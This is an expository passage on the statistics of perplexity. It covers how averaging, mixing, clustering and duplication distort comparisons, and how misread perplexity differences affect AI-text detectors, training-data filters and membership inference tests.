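Exponentiating mean surprisal to get perplexity magnifies the differences between documents, especially at the high end. A document with a mean surprisal of 10 nats has four times the surprisal of one with 2.5 nats, but its perplexity is about 1,800 times as high. If a researcher exponentiates before averaging, a few such documents can outweigh all the others. That is how Wang and colleagues got an average perplexity of 412 with a standard deviation of 3,546 for ordinary Wikipedia passages.

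If 999 documents in a corpus of 1,000 have a perplexity of 20 and the other, perhaps a garbled file, has 100,000, the arithmetic mean is 120, which is not close to any document's perplexity. The geometric mean is 20.2 and the median is 20.

Even without garbled files, the average perplexity depends on how much the documents' mean surprisals vary, as well as how high they are. If the mean surprisals are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ nats, the average perplexity is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the geometric mean. Two corpora with a geometric mean of 20 would have average perplexities of 22.7 and 33.0 if their standard deviations were 0.5 and 1.0. Mean surprisal usually varies more among short texts, because each mean comes from fewer tokens. A corpus of short texts can therefore have a higher average perplexity than a corpus of long ones, even if its typical document is no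 harder to predict.

Averages over domains have the same weakness. Magnusson and colleagues averaged the perplexities of the domains within each source so that small domains counted as much as large ones. In one source with seven domains, the C4 model's perplexity of 391,171 on scientific preprints dominated the average. If the other six domains had all had a perplexity of 10, the average would have been about 55,900, compared with a geometric mean of 45 and a median of 10.

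The median is the most resistant of these measures because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest values are. This can also be a drawback, since the median might barely change if a conversion error made 30% of a corpus unreadable. A researcher who finds a large gap between the median and the average should read the documents with the highest perplexity and decide whether they are errors or a genuine part of the corpus.

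### Chats and reports

Pooling avoids the problem of outliers but gives each kind of text a weight equal to its share of the tokens. This can reverse a comparison. Suppose corpora A and B both contain chats and reports, and B is less predictable in both:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal of chats (nats) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mean surprisal of reports (nats) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Share of tokens in chats | 80% | 20% |
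| Pooled mean surprisal (nats) | 2.64 | 2.36 |
| Pooled perplexity | 14.0 | 10.6 |

A has the higher pooled perplexity because it consists mostly of chats, which are harder to predict than reports in both corpora. B's texts are 0.2 nats harder than A's of the same kind, which alone would make B's perplexity 22% higher. But B's share of chats is 60 percentage points lower, and each point lowers its mean surprisal by 0.008 nats, for a total of 0.48 nats. B's mean is therefore 0.28 nats below A's. With these surprisals, A has the higher pooled perplexity whenever its share of chats exceeds B's by more than 25 points.

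Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward H. Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes a similar reversal when scoring language models, in which one model can do better than another when researchers average scores over samples, but worse when they compute a single score from all the data together. The paper adds that the combined figure is only sometimes the right one to use.

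Corpus B takes less space per token than A when compressed with this model, but this doesn't show whether B's writers are less predictable than A's when writing the same kind of text. The separate rows show that, as would reweighting both corpora to a common mixture.

Counting by document replaces one mixture with another, so the problem remains. If every chat has 100 tokens and every report 2,000, chats make up 99% of A's documents and 83% of B's. The geometric means are then 16.3 for A and 17.6 for B, a difference of 0.08 nats instead of 0.2. The corpora are in the same order as in the separate rows, but only because most documents in both are chats.

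Benchmark designers also choose how much text to take from each source. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for about 100,000 tokens from most domains in each half of Paloma. One collection of academic papers has 167 domains, so it makes up 27% of the benchmark's tokens, while the general sample of C4 makes up 1.6%. They point out that web text therefore counts for much less in the pooled perplexity than it does in most training corpora.

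### Tokens from one document are not independent

Most corpora are samples, and another sample from the same source would have a slightly different perplexity. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies between samples, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For $N$ independent tokens whose surprisals have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of mean surprisal is $s/\sqrt{N}$. Multiplying it by the perplexity gives the approximate standard error of the perplexity.

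Some software reports an uncertainty of this kind. The *Perplexity* documentation for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, lists a perplexity of 6.233 ± 0.038 for Llama 3 8B on WikiText-2. The program assumes that the values for individual tokens follow a bell curve, without accounting for which article each token comes from.

A corpus is collected in whole documents, and surprisal can differ between them. It may be high throughout a report full of chemical names and low throughout a form letter. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015) shows that word frequencies within a book fluctuate far more than independent sampling would predict. For comparing word frequencies, *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) therefore proposes treating a corpus as a sample of documents.

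A formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language model tests does this for averages. Miller had in mind exams with several questions about the same passage, but tokens in a document have the same structure. If $s_{d,i}$ is the surprisal of token $i$ in document $d$ and $H$ is the pooled mean, the clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_d\sum_i\sum_j (s_{d,i}-H)(s_{d,j}-H)}.$$

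The two inner sums multiply a document's total deviation from $H$ by itself. That total is $n_d(H_d-H)$, so the formula simplifies to

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_d n_d^2\,(H_d-H)^2}.$$

A researcher therefore needs only the length and mean surprisal of each document. If tokens in the same document vary independently, their deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If all tokens in a document had the same surprisal, each document would count as a single observation.

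On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On another test, with about three questions per group, the ratio was only 1.10. Documents often contain thousands of tokens, so the difference between the two standard errors can be much greater for perplexity.

### A million tokens from 40 documents

Suppose that the surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats, that documents' underlying mean surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and that the overall mean is 2.5 nats, a perplexity of 12.2. Suppose also that a document's length doesn't affect its mean, so that the table isolates the effect of sampling.

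| Documents | Tokens per document | Total tokens | 95% interval for perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 | 11.1 to 13.4 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 100,000 | 11.1 to 13.4 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 1,000,000 | 11.8 to 12.6 |
| 4,000 | 250 | 1,000,000 | 12.0 to 12.3 |

The formula that treats tokens as independent would give an interval of 12.1 to 12.3 for any sample of a million tokens. If those tokens come from 40 documents, the correct interval is about 16 times as wide. Scoring ten times as many documents would reduce its width to about a third, but scoring ten times as much of each document would barely narrow it.

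The loss of information follows from a classical formula that Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, applies to percentiles. For groups of $m$ observations with correlation $\rho$ within a group, the variance of the estimate is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be for independent observations. In the 40-document example, $\rho$ is only 0.01 (0.3² divided by 3²), but $m$ is 25,000, so the factor is about 251. The million tokens are worth about 4,000 independent ones.

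The correlation between rows from the same document depends on the statistic being estimated. In Noonan's experiment, 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents gave as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. A researcher who reports median perplexity therefore can't reuse the effective sample size calculated for the mean.

Unequal document lengths make the pooled figure more uncertain. When differences between documents account for most of the uncertainty, the equivalent number of equally long documents is $N^2/\sum_d n_d^2$, where $n_d$ is the length of document $d$ and $N$ is the total length. For the two reports and three messages, this is 1.98, so the pooled perplexity of 8.5 is about as uncertain as one from two equally long documents.

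Magnusson and colleagues chose their sample sizes by measuring how much perplexity varied across 20 random subsamples of C4 at each of several sizes. But C4 consists of web pages, and the same number of tokens covers far fewer books. The researchers acknowledge that some of Paloma's domains, especially those with books, contain only dozens of documents.

When two corpora are sampled separately, the standard error of the difference in mean surprisal is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$. Suppose each has 40 documents like those in the first row of the table, and B's mean is 0.1 nats higher. B's perplexity is then 10.5% higher than A's, but the 95% interval runs from 3% lower to 26% higher. By Miller's formula for sample size, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 140 documents from each corpus.

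### Resampling documents, authors and sources

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. From a corpus of 40 documents, a program draws 40 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once. It calculates the perplexity of this new set, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The program needs only each document's total surprisal and number of tokens, so the model doesn't have to score the documents again.

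Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages of many observations. For pooled perplexity, a researcher can calculate the interval for mean surprisal and exponentiate its endpoints. The bootstrap is more useful for medians and for averages of perplexities, which have no equally simple formula. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) resamples whole source examples for a similar reason, since some of its statistics are correlations. lm-evaluation-harness also resamples documents to estimate the standard error of pooled perplexity.

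Running more bootstrap repetitions makes the calculation more precise but, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) explains, doesn't add data. The paper's 10,000 repetitions still gave wide intervals for a test with 45 examples. With very few documents, the bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty, because it can't include kinds of text that the sample missed.

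Even whole documents are not independent if one person wrote many of them. Forty articles by five journalists are closer to five observations than to forty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two remedies. The cluster bootstrap picks people at random and keeps all their texts, while the more conservative hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts of each person it picks. The same problem and remedies apply to documents from one website, company or court district if they share a style or template.

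The right level to use isn't always obvious. Noonan gives the example of 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs, which come from only 35 articles. Paragraphs from the same article share a subject, so treating them as independent would need some justification. When in doubt, researchers can calculate the interval at both levels and report the wider one.

A wider interval doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models using 1,200 pairs of research proposals, six from each of 200 sets. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the intervals for four models by 11 to 27%, but the most common ranking of the models stayed the same.

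All these intervals cover only sampling uncertainty. With millions of chats and reports, the intervals for A and B would be tiny, but the order of A and B by pooled perplexity would still be the reverse of their order on chats alone and on reports alone.

### Duplicated documents

Copies of a document add tokens but no new evidence about the source. If a corpus contains 25 copies of each of 40 documents, a bootstrap that treats all 1,000 files as separate makes the interval one-fifth as wide as it should be. In the example with 25,000 tokens per document, it would run from 12.0 to 12.4 instead of from 11.1 to 13.4. Similarly, in one of Noonan's simulated cases, 200 observations in 50 groups of identical members provide only as much information as 50 independent observations.

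Duplicates also change the estimate when only some documents have copies. Suppose a mailbox contains 1,000 different emails with a mean surprisal of 3 nats per token and 1,000 copies of an automatic notice with a mean of 0.5 nats, all of the same length. The mailbox's pooled perplexity is 5.8, but it would be 20.0 with only one copy of the notice.

Whether to remove the copies depends on the question. Someone estimating the total size of the emails when each is compressed separately should keep them, while someone studying how people write should keep only one copy of each. If the copies stay in, the bootstrap should resample all copies of a document as one group.

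Exact matching misses notices that differ only in a name or date, so near-copies also need grouping. Chunks of a single book share an author, a subject and a style, so a bootstrap that treats 500 of them as 500 documents will again give an interval that is too narrow.

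## Misread differences between groups of documents

A difference in perplexity can be far too large to be due to chance and still have a different cause from the one a researcher has in mind. This is a problem for people who use perplexity to detect AI-written text, select training data, or find out whether a model was trained on a document. They infer authorship, quality or training history from perplexity because they can't observe it directly, but perplexity also depends on vocabulary, subject and date.

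### Low perplexity as a sign of AI authorship

A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a token it has given a fairly high probability. Other language models, trained on much the same data, tend to give that token a high probability too, so AI-written text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. The simplest detectors label a document as AI-written if its perplexity under a language model is below a threshold.

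Predictable human writing can also fall below the threshold. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors widely used in March 2023. They collected 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

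On average, the seven detectors labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but only 5.2% of the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity under GPT-2 XL than the other TOEFL essays.

Error rates like these can make AI use appear to differ widely between groups when it doesn't. Suppose a university checks 100 essays from each of two groups, and AI wrote ten in each. The detector flags nine of the ten AI essays in each group, but it also flags 5% of the human essays in the first group and 61% in the second. In total, it flags about 14 essays in the first group and 64 in the second, so the second appears to use AI almost five times as often.

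The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. Age, the essay questions and preparation for the exam could also have affected perplexity. Liang and colleagues therefore also asked ChatGPT to change the vocabulary of the same essays, making the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's and simplifying those in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

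| Essays | Average share flagged before | Average share flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, richer vocabulary | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American, simpler vocabulary | 5.2% | 56.7% |

Perplexity rose for the TOEFL essays and fell for the American ones. The American result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays and a detector that flags them is not entirely wrong. That objection doesn't apply to the TOEFL essays, which the detectors were less likely to attribute to AI after ChatGPT had edited them. The richer vocabulary evidently outweighed any traces of the editing.

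The team also looked at 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the team adjusted for the reviewers' ratings. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of about 0.03, and an author's location is only a rough guide to their first language.

Perplexity can also mislead by making machine-written text look human. When ChatGPT wrote 31 college application essays, the best detector caught all of them. When ChatGPT was then asked to "elevate" the text with literary language, no detector caught more than 13%.

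The seven detectors included trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to separate human from AI text, so low perplexity may not be the direct cause of every false alarm. Text length may also affect the error rate. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin responded that its false positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

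### Binoculars and the capybara problem

A detector that uses only perplexity has a further weakness, because it scores a text without the prompt the writer was given. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given that request, but when it is scored alone, the pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysics" makes the perplexity high enough to suggest a human author.

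Their detector, Binoculars, compares the text's surprisal with the surprisal one would expect at the same points in the text. It uses two closely related models with the same tokenizer. Let $q$ stand for the probabilities from one model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, and $r$ for those from the other, Falcon-7B. In the researchers' standard set-up, the score is

$$B=\frac{-\sum_i \log q(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\sum_i\sum_v r(v\mid x_{<i})\,\log q(v\mid x_{<i})},$$

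where $x_{<i}$ is the context of token $x_i$ and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The numerator is the text's total surprisal. The denominator is the total surprisal that would be expected if every token had come from Falcon-7B's predictions. Divided by the number of tokens, it is the logarithm of what the paper calls cross-perplexity. A score below 0.901 counts as AI-written.

The capybara passage had a mean surprisal of 2.20, well above the average for both human and AI text, but its score was 0.73, so the expected surprisal must have been about 3.0. Such an odd subject leaves many possible continuations, but GPT-4's words were more probable than a typical draw from the predictions.

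The same division can protect a writer with a small vocabulary. Suppose a learner's essay has the same mean surprisal as the capybara passage, 2.20, so a perplexity threshold would treat the two identically. The essay's plain sentences leave fewer likely continuations, so its expected surprisal is also 2.20. Its score is then 1.0, about the average for human writing.

Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts across news, creative writing and student essays, while flagging 0.01% of the human texts as machine-written. Hans and colleagues also tested it on essays from a website for learners of English. It classified 99.67% of them correctly, both in their original form and with corrected grammar.

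This is a much better result than Liang and colleagues found for older detectors, but it comes from a different experiment. Correcting an essay's grammar leaves most of its vocabulary unchanged, whereas Liang and colleagues had changed the vocabulary. At 99.67% accuracy, Binoculars also flagged about one human essay in 300, compared with one in 10,000 in the main tests.

Binoculars doesn't solve the problem of memorised text. It labelled three of eleven famous texts as AI-written, and the US Constitution had the lowest score, 0.76. These texts appear so often in the models' training data that the actual next word is far more probable than a word typically sampled from the models' predictions. Hans and colleagues accept this as correct behaviour for a detector of text that a model could have produced, but the label is still wrong about who wrote the Constitution.

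### Newer detectors and different groups of writers

Many detectors no longer rely on perplexity alone. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a paper on academic writing by non-native speakers, sorts 13 of them into groups. Some use simple token statistics, such as average log probability. Others, including Binoculars, compare probabilities in more elaborate ways but need no labelled examples. The rest are trained classifiers, which can use any feature that separates human from AI text in their training examples.

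Pangram is a trained classifier. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared it with two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and with an open-source RoBERTa-based classifier. Their 1,992 passages covered six genres, from news and novels to résumés, and four models of the time generated the AI versions. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mislabeled human or AI text. It was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without missing much AI text.

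The other two commercial detectors had false positive rates of at most 1% on longer texts, according to The Decoder. BFI's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that the RoBERTa classifier flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written. RoBERTa is also a trained classifier, so training on examples doesn't by itself make a detector reliable. Pangram's results don't make low perplexity better evidence of AI authorship either, because Pangram does not simply measure perplexity.

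Epoch AI, a research group, designed a test of AI detectors that includes AI text in the style of a particular author. The Decoder describes a test of this kind with 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. If the passages were independent, a detector that flagged none could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. The uncertainty is greater because the passages came from only 99 authors, with an average of five each. The detectors missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text but far more when the AI had imitated an author.

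A low average error rate can also hide a high rate for one group of writers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that audits have repeatedly found higher false positive rates for non-native English authors and some other groups. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen detectors flagged essays by learners of English more often. Features other than first language could also matter, and *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors, covers seven types of bias, including dialect, formality, age and school grade.

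*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* offers an explanation for part of these gaps. Detectors may respond to how regimented a text is, and some groups write under regimented conditions more often. An exam essay with a fixed structure and a time limit may look machine-like whoever writes it. Researchers who compare learners' exam essays with native speakers' blog posts may therefore mistake an effect of the exam for an effect of the writers' first language. Giving both groups the same task under the same conditions would separate the two effects.

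*Amplifying, Not Learning* argues that trained detectors, like likelihood scores, largely measure how typical a text is. If that is right, a better detector will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will still tend to affect people who write in a typical way.

Anyone who wants to compare AI use between groups therefore needs a false positive rate for each group, which can be measured on texts from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does this for university applications by running GPTZero and Pangram on essays from earlier years. Both detectors had very low false positive rates when only their "AI" label counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less certain verdicts, so the choice of label can matter as much as the choice of detector.

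### Perplexity as a measure of quality

Developers of language models start with far more web text than they want to use, much of it lists of keywords, menus and garbled pages. Sorting it by perplexity takes little computation. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple language model for each of 48 languages, trained on Wikipedia, that predicts each token from the four before it. It scores each web page with the model for its language, then divides the pages into three equal parts, the head, middle and tail. The head has the lowest perplexity and therefore most resembles Wikipedia.

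To test whether the head was better training data, Wenzek and colleagues used each part to train word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They then measured how well the embeddings solved analogies between words:

| Part of the web text | English analogies correct | Polish analogies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Tail | 62.0% | 59.9% |

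The ranking is consistent, but some analogies, such as those about countries' capitals, favour models trained on text that resembles an encyclopedia. This can't fully explain the English result, because the gap between head and tail was even larger on analogies about grammar than on those about meaning. In a second experiment, models trained on the head did better than models trained on Wikipedia itself. That is a good reason to use web text, but it provides little evidence about the filter, because no model in that experiment was trained on the middle or the tail.

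Wenzek and colleagues call perplexity a relatively good proxy for quality. News and well-written pages ended up in the low-perplexity head, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. But valid text also landed in the high-perplexity tail if its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, including speech-like blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues therefore did not delete any text based on its score. According to *SWEb* (2024), the later RedPajama-Data v2 also supplies CCNet's scores with other quality signals and leaves the cut-offs to the user.

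A developer who keeps only the low-perplexity head will therefore lose informal writing along with the rubbish. The same applies to dialect. Wikipedia contains little dialogue with spellings like those in *Nights with Uncle Remus*, so a model trained on it would give such text a high perplexity however well written it was.

The same perplexity score means different things in different languages. The English model was trained on 534 million units of text and the Gujarati model on 12 million, and the spread of perplexities differed greatly between languages. Wenzek and colleagues attributed such differences to the size of each Wikipedia, not to the quality of each language's web pages, and set a separate cut-off for each language. A single cut-off would have penalised languages with a small Wikipedia.

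### Why some filters keep the high-perplexity text

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used a different method and reached almost the opposite conclusion about which documents to keep. They trained a small model with 125 million parameters on a random part of the dataset they wanted to filter, then scored the rest with it. They tried keeping the half of the documents with the lowest, middle and highest perplexity, and trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on what remained.

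Keeping the half of the documents with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, which has many curated sources and only 16% general web pages. Keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma, which is 81% web pages. The table gives the average accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

| Dataset and model size | Documents kept | Accuracy without filtering | Accuracy with filtering |
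|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | Highest perplexity | 13.73 | 15.62 |
| Pile, 3 billion | Highest perplexity | 18.63 | 20.67 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | Middle | 13.84 | 15.35 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | Middle | 19.20 | 19.79 |

On the Pile, the larger model reached the accuracy of the model trained on unfiltered data in 1.45 times fewer training steps. The gain on Dolma was less robust, shrinking from 1.51 to 0.84 points when the smaller model trained for five times as long.

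The apparent contradiction with CCNet comes from the use of different scoring models. A model trained on Wikipedia gives low perplexity to text that resembles Wikipedia. A model trained on a sample of the whole dataset gives low perplexity to whatever is common or repetitive there, and Ankner and colleagues describe its score as closer to a measure of difficulty. The best documents have low perplexity under the first model and high perplexity under the second, so perplexity can't measure quality in both cases.

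*When Less is More* (2023) found that web text from the middle of the perplexity range made the best training data, and that results depended on the scoring model. Scores from a model with 52 billion parameters produced better training data than scores from one with 124 million. Changing the scoring model's training data from Wikipedia to web pages also changed the results.

Filtering by perplexity also changes the mixture of sources, which could explain part of the gain. In the Pile, the shares of two collections of web text nearly doubled, while those of medical papers, scientific preprints and computer code fell to a third or less of their original size. Code and papers often have low perplexity per token because they contain many set patterns. They are also often long, which may lower their perplexity further.

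The task scores are consistent with this explanation. In all four comparisons, language understanding improved and symbolic problem solving, which includes mathematics, got worse. On the Pile, the 3-billion-parameter model's score for symbolic problem solving fell from 4.88 to 2.91. The filter may have helped mostly by replacing code and papers with ordinary prose, which suits most of the 33 tasks. Keeping the highest-perplexity half of each source would hold the mixture of sources constant and show how much of the gain remained.

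A perplexity filter can also favour some documents because of their length. Short documents tend to have higher perplexity, so a rule that keeps high-perplexity documents will favour them. Their scores also vary more, so a rule that keeps mid-range scores will tend to drop them. CCNet's model uses at most four tokens of context, which removes most of the difference in average perplexity but not the difference in variability.

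A more recent paper, *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), proposes replacing perplexity filters with a faster method based on how frequent a document's tokens are in general, and tests it with most of the training settings from Ankner and colleagues. To the extent that token frequencies can replace perplexity, a perplexity filter is mostly responding to vocabulary, which is what separates a specialist forum from an encyclopedia.

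### Low surprisal as a sign of training data

Training lowers a model's surprisal on the texts it is trained on, so an unusually low surprisal might reveal that a text was in the training data. Researchers call tests for whether a text was in the training set membership inference attacks. People have used them to look for copyrighted books, private information and leaked exam questions.

The simplest test of whether a model has seen a text uses mean surprisal alone, but a repetitive text has low surprisal whether or not the model has seen it. More elaborate tests are meant to correct for this. One subtracts the text's surprisal under a second, reference model. Another divides by the text's size after ordinary file compression. A third replaces some words and checks whether the original has lower surprisal than the altered versions. A fourth uses only the least probable tokens, on the theory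 that an unseen text contains more tokens with very high surprisal.

Researchers usually report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like training data than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

In Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, five tests of this kind met models whose training data was public. The models, from the Pythia family, had learned from the Pile, which has a randomly chosen test set that they never saw. With these as non-members, almost every result was below 0.6. Computer code was the exception. Duan and colleagues then kept the largest model and changed only how they chose the non-members:

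| Wikipedia articles used as non-members | AUC, surprisal alone | AUC, minus reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Random articles from the test set | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| Test articles that share little wording with the training data | 0.666 | 0.677 |
| Articles from August 2023 onwards | 0.680 | 0.796 |

The model's memory of its training articles was the same in every row. The tests improved because the other articles became less like the training data. In the second row, at most 20% of the seven-word sequences in each of those other articles appeared in that data. Newer articles naturally share less wording with it because they describe new events and use new terms. Their average overlap was 13.9%, while for the random articles the paper gives 32.5% in one place and 39.3% in another.

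Subtracting a reference model's surprisal cancels the entropy of the text but not differences in divergence. If the reference model predicts text about recent subjects better than the model under test does, the subtraction can even make an effect of the texts' dates look more like memorization. This may be why the values in the last column rise so steeply.

Most earlier studies with impressive results had used this kind of comparison, with older documents as members and newer ones as non-members. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) checked six such datasets with a program that counts words without using a language model. On WikiMIA, a popular dataset of Wikipedia articles about events, the program reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the original membership test. The most useful words for telling the two groups apart were years, such as 2014 and 2023.

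Attempts to match the two groups often left other differences between them. In one dataset of old books, members and non-members had similar publication years, between 1850 and 1910, yet the word counter separated them almost perfectly. Project Gutenberg, the source of the books, had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. Even without the first and last tenth of each book, the word counter reached an AUC of 0.89, partly because the more recently uploaded books contained fewer offensive words.

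Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, also beat the best published result on all eight datasets they examined without using the language models. On WikiMIA, with false positives limited to 5%, the best published membership test had identified 43.2% of the members. Looking for dates in the text identified 52.3%, and a word-based classifier identified 94.7%. Even documents written a month apart differed in their wording. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command from one conference's paper template.

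When a classifier succeeds without the language model, results on these datasets can't show whether a membership test detects memory or differences in wording, though the membership tests may have used different clues from the classifier. Random splits can separate the two explanations. Meeus and colleagues found that on random samples from the Pile, their word counter was close to guessing, as it should be, and neither the older membership tests nor five newer ones did significantly better than chance.

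Removing overlapping documents from a random split can make its two groups differ again. Two random samples often share passages, so Duan and colleagues also published versions without the non-members that overlapped most with the training data. On the strictest version, Meeus and colleagues' word counter reached 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on code, because removing the overlap had left mainly unusual documents as non-members.

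### Stronger membership tests

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership tests do work if researchers combine the evidence from many documents. This is plausible because a reduction in surprisal too small to detect in one document can show up in the average of thousands. But a tiny difference in date or style will show up in the same way, so pooling makes it more important to choose the comparison documents at random or match them very carefully.

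The strongest evidence comes from training some models with a document and others without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of collections of web pages. They compared each page's surprisal under the model being tested with its surprisal under 128 other models, only some of which had trained on that page. Because each comparison involves a single page, the page's subject, wording and date can't create a difference.

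This test clearly beat guessing, so ordinary training does leave a trace, though a faint one. For models trained on each page once, with an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. Repetition made the trace stronger. The AUC was 0.62 for a small model trained with one pass over all its data, and 0.74 for one trained with two passes over half as much. Documents with many copies online should therefore be easier to identify than those that appear once.

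The largest of these models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have, and the larger models in this experiment were not consistently easier to test. Most outsiders also can't use the method, because they can't retrain a commercial model even once. A publisher might find that a chatbot's underlying model has lower perplexity on the publisher's old articles than on its new ones. Training on the old articles would explain this difference, but the model would probably show the same difference if it had been trained only on other newspapers from those years.

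## Comparing models on a fixed text

Language model developers avoid many of these problems by comparing models on the same text. The text's entropy, even if unknown, is the same for every model, so the model with the lower mean surprisal assigns probabilities that are, on average, closer to the true ones for that kind of text.

The models can still differ in their tokenizers. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3 and 100,000 for GPT-4, so perplexity would average the same text's surprisal over a different number of tokens for each model. The amount of context also has to match, because more context lowers perplexity. Formatting can matter too. A model may predict a program better if the file name comes first, or worse if someone has replaced the tabs with spaces.

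The choice of text can favour a model that trained on similar material. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided against comparing models by their loss on a fixed text. They combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the resulting models on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests. By that measure, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma because a low perplexity on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a low one on others.

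### Thirteen models and one codebase

AI companies rarely publish their loss figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on 22 November, is an exception. It reports results for 13 models from OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. The scores are for base models, which have finished pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. They have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems and behaving as assistants.

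OpenAI has for years compared models by their loss on its own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its codebase from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The code is useful for this because it isn't online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. In a conversation quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about that model, OpenAI staff joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

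The published figures are log-perplexities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that they use natural logarithms, so the exponential gives the perplexity:

| | Log-perplexity (nats) | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 |
| Upper limit for the most recent models | 0.80 | 1.15 | 2.23 |

These values are far lower than those for prose. The tutorial chapter *Evaluation* lists a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on a standard collection of news text, and Llama 3.1 8B had 6.4 on Wikipedia articles in Taylor and McCoy's test. Code is full of tokens that are easy to predict, such as closing brackets, indentation and the names of variables that appeared a few lines earlier. Perplexity can depend more on the text than on the model. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 1.92 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the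 last word of a passage.

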